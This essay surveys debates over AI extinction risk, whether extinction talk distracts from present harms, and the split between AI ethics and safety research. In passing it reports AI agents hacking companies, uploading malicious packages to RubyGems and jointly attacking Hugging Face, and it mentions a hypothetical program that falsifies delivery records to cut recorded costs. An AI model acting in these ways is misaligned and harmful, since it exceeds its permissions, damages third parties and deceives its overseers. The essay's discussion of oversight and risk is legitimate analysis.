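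Contractualists can object too, because Scanlon thinks people have reason to want their own choices to shape what happens to them. A contented person's complaint still seems weaker than that of the tyrant's prisoner. If everyone had freely chosen the guardians, their consent might remove the complaint entirely, but only for the generation that chose, because their grandchildren would inherit an arrangement they could not end.

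Every framing treats painless extinction as a catastrophe because it still involves killing people. They disagree about how much worse it is than a disaster with survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end a history that had barely begun. Someone who counts only living victims would consider the last 80 million deaths terrible, but far less so than the nearly 8 billion before them.

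*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes three positions on how bad human extinction would be. Parfit held a further-loss view, that extinction is bad partly because of what is lost afterwards. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so the wrong lies entirely in the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better, though many would still object to killing anyone to bring it about.

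Suppose a biased system wrongly denies 2,000 claimants £10,000 each but saves 60 million taxpayers £1 each. The savings come to £60 million and the losses to £20 million, so a simple sum of money favours keeping the system. A more careful sum would allow for a pound mattering more to someone poor, and if it mattered more than three times as much, the losses would outweigh the savings. A contractualist would reject the system whatever the ratio, because no single taxpayer's £1 outweighs a claimant's £10,000. Human rights lawyers would object to the discrimination even if each claimant had lost only £10. The framings differ most in this case, because the wrong has no bearing on humanity's survival.

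### Sacrificing people now for the future

One objection to Bostrom's figures is that if reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, a government could justify wrongly detaining a million people to achieve it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, say that the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would have governments impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, say that most people do not share the values behind the longtermist argument.

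Bostrom answers that maxipok is only a rule of thumb, since there are clearly "moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe". Ord warns readers of *The Precipice* against fanaticism and against acting without integrity. A person can consistently care greatly about the far future and refuse to imprison innocent people for its sake. That refusal protects people from imprisonment but does less to prevent neglect. A government that never violated anyone's rights could still move money from hospitals to distant risks until patients died.

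Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving future people out of the calculation. Using Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, cutting the 1% risk by a tenth would be worth more than $3 trillion to the roughly 340 million people in the United States. Governments could therefore use their existing methods to justify spending far more on prevention. The estimate relies heavily on Ord's 10% figure for AI, but even a much lower figure would justify a good deal of spending.

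Longtermists also disagree with one another about priorities. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts for the sake of argument that the far future matters most but rejects maxipok because many other ways of improving the future may do as much good as preventing existential catastrophe.

David Thorstad doubts the huge estimates of future lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that surviving one danger does not guarantee a billion more years. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in each century, it can expect four more centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that makes 4 billion future lives, instead of the 10 quadrillion expected over a billion years. If the risk is 1% per century, the figure is about 100 billion. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep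 the risk below two in a million in every century, and people today have little control over most of those centuries.

Thorstad also thinks Bostrom's population estimates are much too high. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, and the number is falling. In one projection he cites, fertility settles at 1.66 and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are born, even if nothing kills humanity off.

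In the worked example, a 1% chance of losing 4 billion future lives adds only 40 million to the 80 million expected deaths among the living. Future people would still matter, but they would no longer dominate the total. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks every century will be, the less value they would place on preventing any particular extinction.

Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary, and that humanity may be safe for a very long time if it survives the next century or two. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives would bring the expected number back up to 10 trillion. The expected value is then astronomical again, but it depends on an unlikely scenario with an enormous number of lives, so anyone who distrusts arguments based on tiny probabilities of vast gains will distrust this reply too.

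Chatonsky (2026) puts loss of control first without any of these sums. He is a company director who invests in AI companies, and The Ethics Centre, an Australian nonprofit, published his *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* in June 2026. He regards job losses and malicious use as real dangers but loss of control as a deeper one. He calls climate change "the urgent certainty" and AI "the high-stakes prevention bet". He argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is less certain, but that it could come sooner, the worst outcome would be harder to reverse, and nobody has a reliable test of whether a system is aligned. Some academic ethicists share his alarm. Simon Goldstein signed the 2023 statement on extinction while at the Australian Catholic University, the university reported.

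Chatonsky's argument does not depend on how many people will live in the future, so Thorstad's corrections hardly affect it. But Chatonsky does not explain why malicious use should rank lower. A tyrant with obedient machines might be as hard to remove as machines with their own aims, and if irreversibility matters most, both deserve the same priority.

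## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Chatonsky ranks loss of control above AI's other dangers, but some critics think even arguing for such a ranking in public does harm. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the damage AI is already doing. If that is true, someone who warns about superintelligence may unintentionally make life worse for people like the Dutch parents.

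### The claim and its return in 2026

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made one of the fullest cases that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They argued that making extinction a global priority would draw effort away from work on surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers, as well as on climate change and pandemics. They reasoned that governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. They thought that work on known harms, however, would not weaken defences against extinction.

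Their best example is a ban on releasing models that anyone can download. It might stop a dangerous model from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help large companies keep out competitors. They accepted that most people raising the alarm were sincere, and they wanted some research on extinction to continue.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger backed his warning. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see what AI is doing to society. Marcetic also blamed exaggerated claims about AI for encouraging armies and hospitals to use it before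 it was ready. This complaint is separate from distraction, since an officer who thinks AI is nearly superhuman can trust a false report and do harm however much attention the public pays to bias.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument as a deduction with two premises. The first lists four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians steering legislation the same way. The second is that these effects would distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. They are not neutral, since Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but they are right that each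 step needs its own evidence.

People who say that talk of extinction is a distraction usually mean several things at once. They may mean that it makes the public worry less about present harms, that it diverts money and research from them, that it diverts lawmakers' attention, or that companies promote it for these purposes. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### Public concern

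The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

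Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

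Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The extinction headlines made existential risks seem more real, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

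If talk of extinction distracted the public from present harms, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of those harms. The table shows how the ratings changed. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
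|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh, in the second experiment, is a fall of 0.42 points that just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction seemed to think that bias or misinformation would matter less if it happened. The third experiment was larger and did not repeat this result, and its margin of error makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present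 harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The article's title still slightly overstates the finding. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that she called fears of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she was hardly trying to help the people who hold them.

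A more important limit of the design is that ratings do not force people to choose between risks. Someone who rates extinction at nine out of ten can rate bias at nine as well. Newspapers and parliamentary hearings have limited room, so an editor who runs five stories about extinction may have dropped five about welfare software. The experiment did not test the effect of that substitution, because it compared readers of the extinction stories with people who had read nothing. Some participants also ranked the risks, which forced a choice, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings. The experiment also measured people's views just after a single reading, not after months of alarming news.

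Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since the events of summer 2026, but two later studies, both reported in 2025, suggest that the risk of extinction attracts relatively little public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates worried people slightly more but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

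More intense exposure can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that concern about extinction rose among the 89 people who answered questions before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, and the survey had no questions about present harms, so it cannot show whether the increased concern about extinction displaced concern about those harms.

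Campaigners may not have to choose between the two subjects. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about messages on AI. The message that worked with all of them began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. The groups were small, and their reactions show only what people like to hear. Still, the present harms apparently made the future ones easier for listeners to believe.

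### Money and research

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in funding, expertise or regulation, since donors and universities have fixed budgets even if the public worries about both extinction and present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view, that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

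The available grant figures do not show a collapse in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the pause letter and the statement on extinction, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its annual support for Gebru's institute rose by about two-thirds, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

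These figures rule out only the most dramatic version of the claim. Interest in every aspect of AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, so funding for AI ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The grants are also three years old and went to a few American organisations. A fair test would need to show what donors would otherwise have done with their money, and even the donors would find that hard to say.

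The source of funding for safety research also matters. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, spent heavily on global health too. If it had never worried about AI, more of its money might have gone to malaria than to audits of welfare software. Diverting money from malaria would still be a loss, and Richards and colleagues did warn that a focus on extinction could crowd out problems unrelated to AI. But the people who missed out would not be those whom AI ethicists usually have in mind.

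Richards and colleagues say that methods for detecting manipulation by AI help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Other research helps with only one of these. Swoboda and colleagues say that removing prejudice from training data might make a hiring program fairer but do little to stop a system from seeking power. A laboratory that can hire only one more researcher may therefore have to choose which danger to work on.

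Experts, at least, have not all focused on extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for the period up to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. No single risk dominated, though the short time span may have steered experts away from more remote dangers.

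### Lawmakers

Swoboda and colleagues point to legislation in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems, but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller systems that might be just as harmful. In 2025 he signed laws of both kinds within about two weeks of each other. One requires the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe, and the other requires companion chatbots to respond safely when users talk about suicide.

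President Biden's executive order of October 2023 similarly covered bias, fraud and lost jobs along with more extreme dangers. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration later told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, and Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In this case at least, officials who disliked regulation dismissed concerns about both bias and superintelligence.

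Britain offers better evidence for the distraction claim. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one covered AI's effects on society. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. But Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded at the same time, also narrowed its work. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or free speech. The new priorities were crime and national security more than extinction, and the government may have been trying to please Washington. Even so, a well-funded public body began giving less attention to discrimination.

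A British House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and argues that even the usual list of immediate harms neglects poorer countries. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation was doing political damage before chatbots existed.

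Individual politicians can pursue both subjects. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Phillips (2026), *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). But committees have limited time, and nobody has counted how many hearings on present harms gave way to hearings on extinction. Lists of laws are the best evidence available, and they show that legislators have not abandoned present harms.

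### Criti-hype

Many critics believe that AI companies encourage fears of extinction because the fears make their products look powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was objecting to critics who take an industry's boasts at face value and simply call the results bad instead of good. People who write about present harms can make the same mistake. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation on Facebook helped the company, because advertisers want to buy from a company that can change people's minds.

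The same article quotes Brian Merchant, who applied the idea to OpenAI in 2023. He thought frightening customers was no problem for a company selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Gebru likewise told Democracy Now! that executives were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent".

The British writer Richard Seymour revived the charge in two forms within days. In a post that Phillips quotes, he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" that the industry had spread for over a decade "as a PR game". In a more careful essay of 16 September, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say but argues that their belief serves the companies anyway. He reasons that if dangerous AI is coming, conscientious people should build it before others do, and they will need enormous sums of money.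 This version is much harder to refute because it does not require anyone to be lying.

The charge is less convincing as a claim that talk of extinction helps sell AI. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economist Noah Smith compares the companies to the maker of a microwave oven that might kill its owner. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious manufacturers exist. Newport calls the AI companies' warnings "doom trolling" and finds them absurd. That is a fair complaint about the companies' conduct, but it is also a reason to doubt that the warnings attract customers. Although investors and armies may react differently from shoppers, Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge in investment. Funding for generative AI grew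 almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, and the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply.

Some of the people who give warnings have also given up jobs or risked money. Coxon gave up his job and wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, left for METR the same week. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares. Swoboda and colleagues mention a complaint by whistleblowers that such agreements stopped employees from reporting dangers to regulators. A company that wanted its staff to frighten the public would have had no reason to ask them to sign such agreements.

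Sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere but not that they are right, so it is a better answer to Seymour's post than to his essay. The companies' lobbying is more revealing. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million to fight strict regulation.

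This record is consistent with the suspicion that some executives like to sound worried as long as they don't have to give anything up, but not with the idea that they want governments to act on extinction instead of present harms, because they have resisted laws about both. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it gave the amended California bill lukewarm support.

The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction can also serve a company's interests. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculation crowd out nearer problems while Meta was letting anyone download its models for free. Rules meant to prevent extinction might have ended that practice. Agüera y Arcas was a Google vice president when he co-wrote the Noema essay. Their employers' interests do not make either man wrong, and the same applies to Hubinger.

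### Could dismissing extinction be the distraction?

Two days before Seymour's essay appeared, David Futrelle reversed the accusation in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine (Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). He listed incidents made public since the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a store of code used throughout the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, though OpenAI called their actions "benign". Futrelle's advice was to be afraid and "regulate aggressively".

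Incidents like these raise both concerns. When somebody else's AI breaks into a company's computers, the company suffers a present harm, and the break-in is also a small example of what Carlsmith fears. A rule requiring laboratories to contain their agents would address both, so the two concerns compete less than they did in 2023, when loss of control was mostly theoretical.

Phillips, replying to critics such as Seymour, says that people misremember the fable of the boy who cried wolf. A wolf does come in the fable, and the false alarms are harmful because nobody responds when it arrives. He also points out that many people who call for precautions, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, work for neither the companies nor their investors. Bailey's warning was about banks, not extinction, so it supports Phillips's view that advanced AI is dangerous more than it supports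 Coxon's forecast.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that compared talk of AI doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand". His rule is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside therefore needs an exceptionally strong case, much as a prosecutor needs a stronger case than the defence. Price sees no reason to choose between near and distant risks, and thinks regulators would handicap themselves by ignoring either.

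Richards and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God, and observe that governments spend little on stopping asteroids because a strike is so improbable. The asteroid comparison assumes that an AI catastrophe is similarly improbable, which is the point in dispute. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from AI. If he is roughly right about both, AI deserves far more attention than asteroids get, but most of the attention it now receives is wasted if it is as unlikely as an asteroid to kill everyone.

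Richards and colleagues' claim of asymmetry also depends on how likely a catastrophe is to come soon. Work on biased software does not harm efforts against extinction if there is plenty of time. But if Christiano is right that a takeover could happen within three years, inspectors who spend those years on hiring software cannot spend them on AI laboratories. Calling one problem a distraction from another implies that it matters less. When firefighters leave a flooded cellar for a burning school, the cellar's owner loses out, but nobody would say that the school distracted them.

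Some writers on the left focus on corporate power rather than the probability of extinction. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power, which Gebru also opposes. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why, regardless of how likely extinction is, private companies should have so much influence over the future. People who disagree about the odds could therefore support the same limits on companies. They would still disagree about whether a regulator that could afford one more inspector should send that person to a benefits office or an AI laboratory.

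## How two research fields use the same words and ignore each other

A regulator deciding where to send that inspector would find little research that considers welfare software and dangerous AI agents together. AI ethics and AI safety share much of their vocabulary and publish similar numbers of papers at the main AI conferences, but two recent studies suggest that each field largely ignores the other.

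### Four ways to treat another field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who proposed the idea of accumulative risk, sorted 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by how they treat the other field. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, which both date from 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection, from 35 laboratories and research groups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and from individual researchers.

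One account describes four ways researchers in each field respond to the other. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other field. In disengagement, they avoid its arguments. In compartmentalized coexistence, they acknowledge its concerns but stick to their own agenda, as when a conference puts fairness and alignment on separate panels. In critical bridging, they look for problems that both fields can work on and state openly where they disagree.

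A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and scored each one from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. A fierce attack on existential risk research would score high on engagement and low on integration. The table counts scores of 3 and 4 as high and leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not available.

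| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, and the other 163 fell into the remaining three modes. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though the counts were small (26 and 6). In one confrontational paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that fears of losing control assume AI products work better than they do. Safety papers were about twice as likely to mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing what ethics researchers had said about them.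 They were also more likely to attempt bridging, which doesn't fit the view that only safety researchers are insular.

Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Among the papers that did mention it, 5.5% of the ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether anyone refused to engage. One of the papers they cite as safety work is about training image-recognition networks one block at a time, a topic with no obvious connection to racial injustice. The 95.4% figure therefore overstates how many researchers are avoiding an argument.

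The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only modestly. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were convinced. These later figures are less reassuring than they look, because by then they had seen the model's answers.

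Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 papers would be missing from the other modes, which is more than all the bridging papers it found. The check would probably have caught about two of them.

The sample ends in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. It also leaves out human rights law, so neither half includes Druzin and colleagues' argument from the right to life. The findings cover two groups of researchers and don't extend to people like Türk and Leo, who are outside both groups.

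### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation by looking at who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. About 45% of these contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both. They labelled researchers in the same way and mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

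Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in the same field. Their figures imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have crossed between the fields.

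The separation is real, but the study may exaggerate it. About half of the 4,564 researchers had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages add up only if every researcher is classed as either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these mixed researchers out or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields.

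Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0% of these chains. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors connecting much of the network, as they do in any academic network.

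Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, which is better evidence that the fields are separate. The share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, so many of them are also separated from one another.

Sorting papers by keyword can put them in the wrong field when two fields share so many words. Roytburg and Miller list "transparency" as an ethics term and "AI transparency" as a safety term.

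### Four shared words

Researchers don't even agree on what "safety" means. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines it as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes several researchers and organisations who use it mainly to mean preventing catastrophes that future systems might cause. Ethics researchers also worry about intended harm. Suppose the police use facial recognition to identify people at a protest. If the system picks out the wrong person, it is unsafe under Lin and colleagues' definition. If it correctly identifies every protester, it may have done what the police intended, but an ethics researcher would say the protesters were less safe.

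Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers see "alignment" as a problem of control and ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice. A delivery company might, for example, tell a scheduling program to reduce the cost of each parcel. A safety researcher would worry that the program might learn to record deliveries that never happened, because that would reduce the recorded cost. An ethics researcher would ask why the company left the drivers' need for rest out of the objective. The ethics researcher could still object to a program that satisfied the safety researcher by doing exactly what the company wanted.

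"Transparency" can mean an explanation for the person affected or for an engineer. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, an ethics researcher might want the bank to tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she earned £3,000 more a year. Research on this kind of advice is called algorithmic recourse. Many safety researchers work instead on mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside a network so that engineers can predict and change its behaviour. These researchers might find that part of the network responds to postcodes in poor districts. That would help the bank repair the program but would not tell the applicant what to do next, and the advice about her income could be accurate without revealing the problem with postcodes.

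Roytburg and Miller pair "accountability", from ethics, with "scalable oversight", from safety, because they think both concern reliable human supervision, but the two have less in common than that suggests. Scalable oversight means supervising a model that is better at a task than its supervisor. In one method, debate, a model defends its answer against a copy of itself, and a person who could not have judged the answer alone decides whether the defence succeeded. Researchers can test such methods on tasks where the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, who then checks the result.

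Accountability is mainly about who must answer for a harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe its aim as justice for the people harmed. If a hospital's AI recommends a dangerous dose, good oversight would help a nurse notice before the patient takes it. If nobody notices, accountability determines who has to explain the mistake and compensate the patient. A hospital could have excellent oversight and still refuse to explain its mistakes or compensate the patients it harms.

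Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, traces these differences to theories of knowledge. She describes most safety researchers as functionalists, who judge a system by what it does and therefore trust test scores. She describes ethics researchers as constructivists, who think what a system is depends partly on the society that builds and uses it. This helps explain why one researcher asks for a benchmark and another asks for interviews with claimants. The methods don't always divide this way, though. ProPublica's journalists exposed the sentencing program COMPAS by comparing error rates, and METR's investigators relied heavily on what the agents had written. Johnson calls her account only one way of looking at the dispute.

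### Where the fields meet

Papers that engage with the other field often discuss whose values a system should follow, the question Leo raised about alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers proposed some form of moral reasoning as a remedy for AI's risks, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Training models on people's preferences appeared in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational papers and 10% of disengaged papers.

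The fields share a subject here but disagree about it. Bridging papers typically use a safety technique to put an ethical choice into practice. Confrontational papers are about whether disputed values can be combined into a single target at all. The fields hardly overlap on more technical subjects. A fifth of the disengaged papers were about making systems robust, for instance against deliberate attacks, but none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers were.

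Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers from both fields to work together on particular problems, even if they never agree about philosophy or join the same community. They argue that otherwise researchers rediscover ideas the other field already has, and problems that lie between the fields go unsolved.

A safeguard against one harm can cause another. Laura Weidinger and colleagues cited evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. A company that measured only toxicity would think it had made progress. Both fields complain that AI tests often fail to measure what they are supposed to, so a shared standard of evidence would be useful to both.

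Another candidate for joint work is the release of models that anyone can download. Safety researchers mostly worry about misuse, while ethics researchers worry that keeping models closed leaves a few companies in control. Any rule about release affects both dangers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also want joint work on how public authorities could check companies racing one another. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the two fields discussed public oversight, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did.

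Another proposal is to study how large numbers of AI systems behave together, which only six of the 163 papers touched on. A year after the sample ended, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, which makes this topic look like the most urgent of the five. A safety researcher could study how the agents coordinated, while an ethics researcher could ask who at OpenAI was able to stop them and what the company owed Hugging Face.

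The evidence for the five proposals is limited. A second language model sorted the 163 papers into themes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check its sorting against independent human judgements. They showed that joint work is rare and that there are plausible subjects for it, but they did not compare the results of joint and separate projects. The claim that joint work produces better research is therefore still a reasonable guess.

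### The case against merging the fields

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would bring most work on bias and privacy into the same field as work on catastrophe. Researchers on all these problems would publish in the same places, and companies would no longer have separate ethics and safety teams. They point out that many harms have common causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in its training data. They also argue that a field that chose projects purely by how much harm they would prevent would do more good than one that favoured work on catastrophes from the start.

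That is almost certainly true of a field that could predict how much harm each project would prevent, but real researchers disagree enormously about those predictions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would rank most projects differently from someone who puts it at one in a million, and in a merged field whoever controlled the money would decide which ranking to follow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank above other work. Safety researchers could reasonably suspect that they would lose from the merger.

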